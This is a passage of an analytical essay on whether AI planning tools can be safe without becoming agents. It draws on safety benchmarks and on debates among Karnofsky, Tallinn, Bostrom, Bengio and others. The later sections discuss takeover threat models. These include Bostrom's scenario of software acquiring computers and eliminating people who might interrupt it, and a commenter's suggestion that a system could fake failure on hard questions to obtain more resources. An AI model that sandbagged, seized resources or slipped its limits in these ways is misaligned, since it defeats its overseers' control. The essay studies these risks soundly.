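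Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, objected that realistic agents are never competent at everything. They proved that if an agent chooses by the current state alone and is imperfect, then for any fixed standard of success there is a long enough goal on which it falls short. They therefore tested an agent on one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. Good performance on these goals guarantees an accurate estimate of the transition's probability, with an error that shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, although their procedure needs the true probability as an input. Their example is tasks on websites, where success often depends on a few crucial steps, such as logging in or submitting an order. An agent that gets those steps right can be completely wrong about how the rest of the site works.

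### Looking inside trained networks

Researchers can also look for a model inside the network. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 study of a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal activity encoded the board position. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike those in its training.

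This network represents where the pieces are now, which is a weaker ability than predicting where they will be. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction and use "world model" only for something that predicts the next state. They cite other studies from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that networks may even learn to plan without a built-in search procedure.

Game-playing programs can do their predicting during training instead of when they choose a move. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined a network that suggests promising moves with a search that plays out their consequences. The network can also pick a move alone, but then extra thinking time doesn't improve the choice. DeepMind trained the network of a later version, AlphaGo Zero, to match the moves that the search had favoured in earlier games. A network trained this way can find a strong move without simulating anything, because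 it has learned from the search's simulations. But if it suggests a bad move, there is no search to correct the mistake.

### Language models on formal planning problems

For several years, researchers argued that language models could only imitate the many plans in their training data. Corrêa and colleagues tested this with 360 newly generated problems, 45 from each of eight standard families, such as stacking blocks, running a lift and coordinating planetary rovers. Each prompt listed every action with its preconditions and effects. The models used no other software, and a separate program checked every plan.

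GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three classical planners solved 234, with 30 minutes for each problem. The language models used far more computing power, but some of their valid plans ran to more than 200 steps. Newer models have since replaced all four language models, so the scores probably understate what language models can do now.

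Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string, which removed the clues in words like "truck" and "drive". This doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses the meanings of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 245 to 231, GPT-5's from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93 and GPT-4.1's from 20 to zero. The weaker models evidently relied heavily on what the names meant.

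Even with random names, Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four of the eight families by their structure, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. But recognition can't explain most of its success. In the four families it never recognised, it solved 134 problems with random names and 141 with the ordinary ones. Its largest drop, from 25 problems solved to 18, came in a family it did recognise.

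Good plans still come partly from familiar strategies. In the block-stacking problems, Gemini often moved every block to the table and built the required towers from there, a well-known method that avoids most of the hard choices. Even so, the model must track where each block is after every move, or it will try to lift one that has another on top of it.

These problems also list what each action does, so the model doesn't have to work it out. Few real requests come with such a list. In the cloning tests by Sivakumar and colleagues, for example, a model had to foresee goal effects for itself and missed that the primers would stick to each other.

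### What a good plan requires

A planner doesn't need to make its own predictions if somebody else has already made them, or if people can try many plans and keep the ones that work. But for an unfamiliar, many-step problem with one chance to get it right, somebody has to predict the effects that bear on the goal. The theorems and test results don't show that anyone has to predict every effect. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that models differ in which parts of the world they represent, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

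The 2024 theorem marks the boundary fairly precisely, since it covers only the variables that influence the utility. If the utility depends only on drying a warehouse at low cost, pump capacity and fuel prices matter, but the town's drinking water doesn't, because poisoning it wouldn't refill the building or raise the cost. However, even a tool that models only the emptying of the building would have to predict solvent fumes if they would drive the crew out before the job was done.

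A planner that can handle a wider range of requests must be able to predict more. The 2025 theorem assumes competence at goals that involve any state of the planner's world. If that world includes the river, one such goal is keeping the river clean, and a tool that could reliably achieve it would need to predict what happens to water that goes down the drain. But when the manager asks only for a dry warehouse, a plan succeeds under the theorem if the warehouse ends up dry. The tool could recommend plan A and still satisfy every assumption, even if it would have correctly predicted the poisoning had the manager asked about the river.

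## How a good plan can still be dangerous

A tool that models only goal effects can recommend plan A without making any wrong predictions, because its model leaves out what happens beyond the drain. Omissions like this are hard to avoid. Researchers who tried to write down the effects of actions for computers ran into three difficulties, all of which arise in the flooded warehouse.

### What an action changes

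The frame problem is how to specify what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of logic-based AI, described it in 1969. Pumping out the warehouse doesn't change the colour of its walls or the price of a tanker, but a program that reasons strictly by logic can't assume this. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, it might need close to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them about facts that an action doesn't change. STRIPS models avoid this with a rule that a fact stays the same unless the action's description mentions it.

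The rule saves a great deal of work, but it can turn an omission into a false forecast. Suppose one of the tool's facts is "the town's water is safe to drink". Whoever described the pumping wrote that it makes "warehouse flooded" false and "warehouse dry" true, but didn't consider the river. After the tool works through plan A, its list still includes the fact about the water, so a manager who checked the list for this danger would be falsely reassured.

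The ramification problem is the difficulty of accounting for an action's indirect effects. Pumping moves flood water into the drain, the drain carries it to the river, and the waterworks draw from the river. Designers could list "contaminates the town's water" as an effect of pumping, but that is true only if the flood water is dirty and nothing filters it on the way. Instead, they usually give the planner general rules, such as "whatever enters this drain reaches the river", from which it derives the effects. These rules also cover spills of diesel or fertiliser that nobody listed. But designers still have to think of the rule about the drain, and the planner has to stop tracing consequences somewhere, because pumping also has trivial effects, such as warming the river very slightly.

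The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that must be true for an action to succeed. For example, a pump needs fuel and a hose that reaches the drain. Leaves could also block the drain, or a thief could take the pump overnight. Planners therefore assume there are no obstacles unless they have information to the contrary.

Developers who judge plans by whether they reach their goals will learn about omitted obstacles much faster than about omitted side effects. If leaves block the drain, the warehouse stays wet, the manager complains, and the developers add "the drain is clear" to the conditions for pumping. But if solvent goes down the drain, the warehouse still dries on schedule and the manager is satisfied. People in the town may fall ill weeks later without anyone connecting the illness to the pumps.

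### Which effects to report

Even a planning tool that predicted every effect of a plan would have to choose which ones to report to the user. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argued over this in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2012 post *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky had imagined a user asking how a plan would affect particular things. Yudkowsky answered that people who ask about effects mean the effects they care about, so the program needs a good deal of information about what people value.

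His example was two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, only one of which destroys her music collection. A program with no information about music's value might describe the two plans identically. It might also offer to free up computer storage without mentioning that this would overwrite everyone's music. Requiring the program to report all changes to files would reveal this, but it's unclear whether that should include changes to its own internal files. Every action has too many consequences for a user to hear them all.

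Yudkowsky's condition for a good report was that it should not describe two outcomes in the same way if people value them very differently. If $d(x)$ is the description of outcome $x$ and $U(x)$ is its value to people, we can write this as

$$d(x) = d(y) \;\Rightarrow\; |U(x) - U(y)| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a difference too small to matter. "Warehouse dry, $2,000 spent" fails, because it fits both an outcome in which the flood water was clean and one in which it poisoned the town. A record of every molecule in the county would pass and be useless. To write something short that passes, the program or its designers must already have a fair idea of $U$.

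Karnofsky agreed that this sounded very difficult in the abstract, but he thought ordinary software developers had solved it many times. Google Maps doesn't think as he does, and he couldn't understand a printout of its calculations, but its route map helps him see how the directions will get him to his destination and what else they involve. Developers create such displays by building something, looking at what it does and revising it. He asked why that method should stop working for general AI.

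Yudkowsky mentioned the program that won Netflix's contest for recommending films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could easily say why it made a given recommendation. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good displays for finding out, and he asked for cases in which his method had failed. A commenter suggested encryption software and the space shuttle's navigation code, whose developers try to prove that a program is safe before running it. Another replied that proofs can leave things out too. A proof that an encryption scheme is secure may ignore how long the computer takes or how much heat it gives off, which an attacker can measure to work out the secret key.

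Karnofsky's answer is most convincing when designers know what users care about and mistakes are obvious and do little harm. Route finding usually meets both conditions, since drivers mainly want to arrive quickly and soon notice if they don't, but it has still led to some serious accidents.

### Navigation accidents

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, studied crashes, strandings and other disasters involving navigation devices. The police forces and road-safety agencies they contacted in the United States and Germany had no list of such incidents, so the team searched news reports, a method borrowed from public health. They found 408 relevant articles in English from 2010 onward. Removing opinion columns and repeated accounts left 158 incidents, in which 52 people died. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science classified each incident.

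The researchers could identify a technical cause in 120 incidents. Missing or incorrect geographic objects, such as roads, contributed to only five. In 64, the map had the road but lacked some information about it or had it wrong:

| Missing or incorrect information | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Physical features, such as width or surface | 30 |
| Clearance height | 17 |
| Traffic rules | 5 |
| Temporary blockages | 3 |
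| Ferry lines treated as roads | 3 |
| Borders between countries | 2 |
| Private land | 2 |
| Limits on bridges | 2 |

A navigation device can find the shortest route using only the positions and lengths of roads, and on most days the road surface makes little difference. A British family in Australia followed their device down an unsealed road, thinking it was a short cut. Torrential rain had turned the road to mud, and they were stuck there for four days.

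Many of these incidents are also failures of plan quality, since a family stuck in mud has not arrived and a lorry jammed under a bridge cannot make its delivery. The tools' designers therefore had good reason to prevent them. In a case closer to plan A, a lorry took a road closed to lorries and killed a father and daughter in a car. Such bans often protect other people, so a driver can break one and still arrive early.

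We can't tell from news reports how common such accidents are, because journalists favour fatal ones, nobody knows how many went unreported, and 97 per cent of the articles came from five English-speaking countries. Lin and colleagues also note that navigation devices have probably saved many lives. Among incidents where they could tell whether the driver was local, 78 per cent involved people from elsewhere, who would have found it hardest to spot a bad route. They recommended leaving roads out of the network until their surface and clearance were known, and taking the vehicle and the weather into account. In a later dissertation, Lin designed remedies for the most prominent causes. Developers can improve a tool this way, as Karnofsky expected, but in this case the evidence they needed included dozens of deaths.

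### Medical advice

Language models now write plans for much less predictable problems. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm the models' medical recommendations could do. The test uses 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, based on questions that primary-care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, and three doctors rated each from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means that the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 means that failing to take it could. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors agree.

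In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, but she wants to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended another infusion, given slowly and with drugs to lessen the reaction. This plan serves the stated goal of continuing treatment, and it even includes a warning that a worse reaction is likely. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, which Wu and colleagues present as the better answer.

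A 2026 revision of the study covers 20 language models and four AI tools made for clinicians. Depending on the system, 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases included a recommendation or omission that could cause severe harm. A reference plan of doing nothing scored 37 per cent, so even the worst system was safer than no advice. Most of the potential harm came from omissions, such as failing to order a crucial test. In the 2025 version, which tested 31 mostly older models, omissions made up 76.6 per cent of severe errors. A doctor who looked only for dangerous steps in a plan would miss these omissions.

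These figures describe what could happen if a doctor treated the plan as complete, not how often patients were injured. The automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the plan only implied it. The scores also combine quality with safety. The goal of a treatment plan is the patient's health, so leaving out a vital test makes the plan both worse and more dangerous.

Wu and colleagues also ran a trial in which 101 doctors wrote plans for six cases each, with and without GPT-5.4. Access to the model improved their plans, but the doctors often left out good recommendations it had made. They would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 if they had added all its suggestions to their own.

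### Laboratories

Tests of laboratory safety come closer to measuring danger separately from success, because an experiment can achieve its goal and still injure someone. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 language and vision models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o answered 86.55 per cent of the text-only questions correctly, but no model scored above 70 per cent when it had to list the hazards in a scenario for itself. The models were better at naming common hazards than at saying what someone might do wrong.

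Of the models tested, all of which are now old, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, scored highest on that task. But it also wrote the longest lists and so had more chances to name the right hazard. When Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, GPT-4o beat it, so GPT-4o-mini's higher original score is weak evidence that capability hardly mattered.

Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, tested newer ones on 164 tasks, using pictures taken by a robot's cameras at laboratory benches, sinks and fume hoods. Models answered multiple-choice questions, then had to identify the hazards and write a safe plan themselves:

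| | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 |

Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o tied on the multiple-choice questions but were almost ten points apart when they had to find the dangers themselves. OpenAI's later model, GPT-5.2, scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o on the open-ended tasks. Some errors come from misreading pictures, such as overlooking transparent glassware, so the scores don't measure foresight alone.

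*LabOPBench* (October 2026) has separate questions on planning experiments and on their safety. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on planning, with 54.7 per cent, but GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude on both reported safety measures, with 42.9 per cent against 33.3 and 50.8 against 40.5. However, there were only 21 safety questions, so a gap of ten points amounts to about two questions.

### Household robots

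*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested language models that wrote plans for a robot in a simulated home, using 750 tasks, of which 450 were hazardous. Of nine designs for a planning system using GPT-4, the most cautious refused only 10 per cent of detailed hazardous instructions. Replacing GPT-4 with any of three open models changed how well the robot completed safe tasks, but changed the average rate of avoiding hazards by less than three percentage points.

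Many of these tasks test whether a planner will obey a harmful instruction more than whether it can foresee harm. The goal "Break the vase" is itself harmful, unlike the warehouse manager's. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the hazards in the benchmark's 210 kitchen tasks were simple, single actions such as throwing or dropping something. The simulator also has no "wet" state, so it can't record when the robot pours water over something. Yin and colleagues worked around this by having GPT-4 judge the written plans.

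*A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) gives a more useful example for planning tools, in which a robot successfully cooks food but creates a fire hazard. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) has 243 tasks of this kind, with an average of 12 hazards and about 22 steps each. To heat a slice of potato, for example, the robot has to take a metal spoon out of the microwave, avoid an expired potato, find a clean plate that isn't metal and shut the fridge afterwards. The models get a complete written description of the room, so errors in visual perception can't explain their failures.

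Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2 per cent of unsafe actions shown one at a time, although it also rejected nearly a quarter of the safe ones. When it had to write whole plans, it completed the task safely 78.19 per cent of the time, and the other eight models scored below 65 per cent. Much of the gap could arise because a long plan has more chances to go wrong, and so needs much better safety knowledge than a single action does. A planner that dealt correctly with each of 12 hazards 98 per cent of the time, independently, would avoid all 12 in only $0.98^{12}$, or about 78 per cent, of its plans. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the models recognise hazards but ignore them when planning, as in Wentworth's story about the fusion generator.

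### Whether better models write safer plans

If capable models reliably wrote safe plans, a hospital or laboratory could choose the best planner and get safety along with quality. The evidence that they do is mixed. In the 2025 version of their study, Wu and colleagues found that medical safety had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. Each measure accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in safety (the square of the correlation). Scores on medical exam questions had no significant correlation with safety.

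Newer models show an even weaker link between capability and avoiding harm on *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how 15 models apply human rights to people's lives. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score by 0.54 points, but it was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on harm, where a higher score is safer.

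Correlations also depend on which models researchers include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of whether AI agents misbehave or give in to harmful requests. The correlation between capability and the misalignment measure weakened from −0.45 to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40. Similarly capable models from different companies differed in safety, so developers' choices seem to matter. These tests concern an agent's conduct, and a model that does well on them can still overlook a hazard in a plan, such as solvent in a drain.

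Part of the weakness may come from the tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually rank models in similar orders, while tests of the same safety concept often don't. The paper notes that safety concepts may have several distinct parts, so disagreement needn't mean that the tests are bad. Random error also hides real relationships. If a test's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that isn't random error, then

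$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{capability}}\,R_{\text{safety}}}$$

where the two $R$s are the reliabilities of the tests. With reliabilities of 0.9 for capability and 0.5 for safety, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.6. A safety test with 21 questions could easily be that unreliable.

Even a strong correlation between models wouldn't guarantee that the best plan for a particular request was safe. The present evidence is weaker than that, so a high planning score can't replace a safety check. Whether a separate check would work depends partly on what information the checker has. If it had the same map as the route finder and no record of the road's surface, it would send the family down the same muddy road.

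## Whether weighing consequences makes a tool an agent

A planning tool could avoid some of these accidents by predicting more of a plan's effects and counting the harmful ones against it. Critics reply that such a tool does much of an agent's work. They may mean that its builders must solve the same engineering problems as an agent's builders, or that the finished tool is dangerous in the same ways. They are largely right about the engineering. Whether the tool shares an agent's dangers depends on what people connect it to, how ambitious their requests are and how it generates plans.

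### The parts of an agent

An agent that empties the flooded warehouse by itself has up to six parts, and a planning tool that weighs harms needs only some of them:

| Part | Tool that weighs harms | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | Predicts where the water will go | The same |
| Standard for outcomes | Ranks a clean river above a poisoned one | The same |
| Search | Compares plans before the manager acts | Compares them again whenever something changes |
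| Ability to act | None, because the manager hires the pumps | Hires and starts the pumps |
| Feedback from results | Only what the manager reports | Measures the water level as it falls |
| Goals that persist between requests | None, because its work ends with the answer | May go on looking for floods to deal with |

The distinctions in the last three rows are less clear in real systems. GPT-5 couldn't carry out its cloning experiments, but scientists gave it the results after each round, so it had feedback. Many agents stop when they finish a task, so they have no goals that persist between requests.

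Builders of both systems have to get the first three parts right. A tool that misjudges how solvent spreads will recommend plan A, and an agent with the same flaw will carry it out. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* makes this point about very advanced AI. According to the comment, if the mathematics has the wrong structure, it hardly matters whether the system is called a tool or an agent, and getting the structure right is not much easier for a tool, though tools may be somewhat safer.

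The tool's builders also have a problem that the agent's builders can avoid, because the tool has to explain its plans to someone. *Tools versus agents*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. One of its plans is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. "Ends human suffering for good" accurately summarizes both, so someone who read only that summary couldn't tell which plan it described.

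### A short loop around a predictor

The parts that a tool lacks may be easy to add. In his emails to Karnofsky in May 2011, Tallinn described a "master" program that keeps asking the predictor which packets of data to send to the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. With feedback included, such a program needs only three steps:

1. Ask the predictor which available action would do most for the goal.
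2. Carry out that action.
3. Add the results to the data and return to step 1.

The loop provides the ability to act, feedback and a persistent goal. All the intelligence is in the predictor, which the loop does not change.

Karnofsky thought Tallinn was probably right, but he doubted that a program sending packets could achieve as much as a well-funded, able-bodied person. He also doubted that anyone would want to write the loop. According to Karnofsky and Tallinn's record, he said that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He argued that even a greedy owner would rather have the machine design a superweapon and display the plan than let it act on its own. In June he added that people wait until they are very confident it is safe before connecting software to something that acts.

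This prediction has held up poorly, since the leading models now routinely run as agents. Tallinn's loop doesn't make the predictor itself an agent, because a copy run outside a loop still only answers questions. But the tool's safety then depends on nobody with access to it writing the few lines of code needed to put it in a loop.

Tallinn also saw a danger in a predictor with no loop around it. More computing power would help it answer a very hard mathematical question, and he wanted Karnofsky to describe the mechanism that would guarantee no harmful side effects. Karnofsky thought of the predictor as a formula and saw no such risk.

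The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in passages that Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length. In his scenario, a programmer gives software a criterion for success and leaves it to find a solution. If the search is sophisticated, the software may first plan how to search, including which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computers. That plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt the work. Bostrom concluded that tools may only appear safe. If powerful tools are likely to behave like agents anyway, he thought it better to build an agent deliberately, so that programmers can more easily see which criteria will determine its output.

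Bostrom's scenario ends in disaster only if the software can carry out its internal plan. A search that can only divide up the memory and processor time it already has can't eliminate anybody, however well it plans. But engineers have to enforce that limit, and useful features weaken it. If the warehouse tool can go online to look up the properties of a solvent, it can already affect the world outside its computer. A commenter on *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* proposed giving the system a fixed amount of energy for each question, after which it must halt. Another commenter asked what would stop the system from faking failure on hard questions until somebody gave it more energy than it needed.

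### Plans that are dangerous whoever carries them out

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he thinks the danger is in the plans, not in the machine's agency. He argues that anyone who achieves something as hard as running a copy of a human brain as fast software will probably have gained enough knowledge and technology along the way to do many other dangerous things.

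Wentworth makes a similar argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Describing a plan to gather resources and use them to reach a goal takes far less information than describing human values. He therefore expects most workable plans for a very hard goal to gather resources in ways that ignore those values. He deliberately describes a list of plans with no agent choosing between them.

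Any claim about most plans depends on how we count them. Bensinger imagines drawing from all the plans that anyone could write in an existing formal language, weighted by length, and keeping those that would succeed. He gives no formula, but a common choice is to halve a plan's weight for every extra binary digit in its description. If $S$ is the set of plans that succeed, $H$ the set of harmful plans and $\ell(p)$ the length of plan $p$, the chance of drawing a harmful one is

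$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{\sum_{p \in S \cap H} 2^{-\ell(p)}}{\sum_{p \in S} 2^{-\ell(p)}}$$

Nobody can calculate this number. Bensinger and Wentworth have reasons for thinking it is close to 1, but the weighting also counts against their view. If seizing the world's power stations adds 20 digits to a plan, the longer plan counts about a million times less than the plan without the seizure. Their case is stronger if many of the shortest successful plans consist only of building a machine that gathers resources and works out the rest.

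The formula also contains nothing about the planner. A real planner is much likelier to propose some plans than others, so the odds that a successful plan is harmful have two factors:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} = \frac{N_H}{N_B} \times \frac{q_H}{q_B}$$

Here $N_H$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless plans that would succeed, and $q_H$ and $q_B$ are the average probabilities that the planner proposes a given plan of each kind. Suppose there are a million harmful plans for every harmless one. If training makes the planner a thousand times more likely to propose a given harmless plan than a given harmful one, harmful proposals still outnumber harmless ones by a thousand to one. If training makes it 100 million times more likely, there is only one harmful proposal for every hundred harmless ones. The argument therefore needs an estimate of $q_H/q_B$ as well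 as $N_H/N_B$, and counting plans gives only the latter.

Bensinger concedes in a footnote that random plans don't approximate what machine learning produces particularly well. He claims only that current methods are leading to systems that are, in the ways that matter, more like random plans than like a civilisation of human geniuses. He argues that people trust ambitious plans partly because human plans are weak and partly because all human planners share a psychology that AI systems lack. He doesn't expect training on human writing to give them that psychology, since a system can model people without being like a person, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud.

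Today's planners are nevertheless far from random. When Gemini solved block-stacking problems, it often used a textbook strategy, and GPT-5 proposed cloning procedures that biologists could recognise and carry out. The medical recommendations that Wu and colleagues tested were sometimes dangerous, but less dangerous than doing nothing. Seizing resources wouldn't help anyone stack blocks or join pieces of DNA, though, so these tasks are poor tests of a claim about superhumanly ambitious goals. Developers also increasingly reward models for results, which makes a model more likely to propose whatever works. If gaining power works, this training would raise $q_H$.

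### Between chess and curing cancer

Richard Ngo objected that Wentworth's argument has the same structure for chess as for taking over the galaxy. His list of nine tasks includes chess, followed by writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and curing cancer. Ngo was sure that the argument fails for chess, thought it very likely fails for the poem and guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis.

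The argument fails for chess because the designers of a chess program can describe every legal move and have it search only those. The program never considers plans to drug the grandmaster, so $q_H$ is zero for them. One commenter objected that an arbitrarily powerful machine might drug the grandmaster anyway, or protect its servers with armour. Another imagined a planner that advises asking the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, to hint at an affair he wants kept secret. Ngo replied that everyone agrees an arbitrarily powerful optimiser is dangerous, but he was asking about the first AI able to do each task, which might be much less like an agent.

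Ngo's question is the right one for people who build planning tools, because they can choose a system no more powerful than the job requires and restrict the steps it may propose. If the warehouse tool could choose only from pumps, hoses, drains and tankers, it could not propose a plan to seize power, but it could still propose plan A, which pumps water into a drain. Such restrictions are also harder to apply to cancer. A planner could be limited to proposing molecules, but someone would still have to plan the trials, manufacturing and fundraising.

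In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky on Discord, Ngo had already suggested that an AI trained mainly to make predictions might understand the world better than people do while being much less agentic. He argued that humans evolved under constant pressure to survive, and that evolution did very little to fit their brains for science. He concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

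Yudkowsky replied that people overestimate how separate such abilities are because they don't know what the abilities have in common. Nobody can train a system to be excellent at driving red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones. He conceded that a system might prove one hard theorem by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns, without the deeper kind of thinking that worried him.

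Developers have since turned language models, first trained to predict text, into capable agents. This fits Yudkowsky's comparison well, since a model that can write a good plan can usually follow one too. He also said, however, that builders could ask for a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. An outstanding planner will almost certainly be able to write harmful plans. Whether it recommends them depends on the standard it uses to judge outcomes, so designers have to get that standard right even if the system never acts.

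### Hard science and outcomes

Barnett and Gillen (2024) identify "hard tasks" as dangerous in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, which they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute while speaking for themselves. Hard tasks are projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Few of the possible sequences of actions succeed, the work demands many different skills, and new kinds of obstacles keep arising. People don't know the steps, so they can specify only the outcome, like asking someone to bake a cake without giving them a recipe.

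Barnett and Gillen define an outcome goal with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much learning one thing tells an observer about another. If $a$ stands for early actions, $s$ for the later state of the world and $g$ for whether the goal was achieved, then

$$I(a;\, g \mid s) \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. An inspector who finds the warehouse dry on Friday learns nothing more about whether the job succeeded by asking how the water left. A rule such as "never pump into a storm drain" works the other way. Someone who has watched the pumping already knows whether the crew obeyed the rule, and the state of the warehouse on Friday adds nothing.

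They argue that an AI capable of hard tasks will behave roughly as though it were pursuing outcomes. It can't have memorised an answer to every obstacle, because there are too many and some will be new. Working out answers in advance would also waste a huge amount of computing power, since most obstacles never arise. So when it meets an obstacle, it must search for a response that still leads to the outcome. Simple rules give limited protection against a system that searches this well. For example, an AI forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell.

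This conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Barnett and Gillen allow that such an AI might also follow constraints, and they don't claim it would pursue outcomes by any means necessary. In their view, it becomes dangerous when its goals or constraints differ from what its designers intended, and they expect such differences because rewarding good behaviour leaves a system's goals imprecise. They also accept that AI can safely do easier work, such as writing fairly simple programs.

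A planning tool can help with a hard task without doing all of this itself. If people carry out each plan, report what went wrong and ask for another, the team as a whole pursues the outcome, and the tool may have no goal beyond the current request. The laboratory that used GPT-5 worked like this on a small scale. Barnett and Gillen expect such an arrangement to be much less efficient, because an AI doing new science constantly needs new facts and skills, and people would have to direct all its learning.

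### Reports without a motive

Karnofsky expected no deception from a tool because it has no aim that deception would serve, and he called it a "category error" to say that such a program wants something. His argument is convincing for the two-step program he described.

Branwen doubts that commercial tools are so simple. Google presumably tests different versions of Google Maps on its users and keeps whichever brings in the most traffic and advertising revenue. Drivers act on the directions, their phones send back data on what happened, and Google revises the software. Branwen calls the result a "secret agent", because the process that shapes the product has a goal even though the route calculation may not. YouTube went further. It replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning, which took account of the later effects of its recommendations.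 In a 2019 talk that Branwen cites, the project's lead author said YouTube could now "lead the users toward a different state".

In later additions to the essay, Branwen writes that he had regarded Bostrom's worry about agents arising inside tools as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI can understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Their proposed Scientist AI has one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could learn to predict what a deceptive agent will do without itself deceiving anyone.

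The proposed training method makes this plausible. A reinforcement learner is rewarded for changing its environment, so anything that gives it more control can help. The Scientist AI would be trained towards a single best set of probabilities, given its data, and its effects on the world wouldn't count in training. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect more computing power to make it both safer and more accurate. By contrast, they cite experiments in which other AI systems became more deceptive with more training. Their proposal is still a research plan, however, and much of it concerns ways to stop an agent from emerging by accident.

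The Scientist AI has an outcome model but no standard for outcomes, and it doesn't search for plans. A tool that recommends the best way to empty a warehouse needs all three. Builders could put the standard and the search in ordinary software around the predictor. The result would closely resemble Karnofsky's pseudocode, with a predictor less likely to have goals of its own. Tallinn's loop would still turn the whole system into an agent. Bengio and colleagues themselves propose connecting the Scientist AI to agents, so that it estimates the harm an agent's action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

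### Whether agents are better or more careful

Even if tools are safer, people may not keep using them. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools partly because people slow things down. If human review takes up a share $h$ of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can at most double its speed. Barnett and Gillen are concerned with AI that makes research 30 times faster, which would leave people only about 3 per cent of the time they now spend on it.

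People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. Strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves, but by around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square were increasingly deciding games.

Branwen also thinks that agents will be more intelligent than tools. He argues that an agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always choose just to report, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But he defines actions very broadly, to include choosing which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and which examples to learn from. A planner can do all of these and still leave the pumps to the manager. AlphaGo became superhuman by playing against itself, which also required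 no action outside a computer. A planner can't run its own experiments in the world, although it can recommend them.

A tool's lack of experience may make it less careful as well as less capable. Branwen points out that Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to moves so poor that no sensible person plays them. A program that has explored bad positions can handle them. Similarly, a planner trained only on accounts of successful projects may have learned little about how projects fail.

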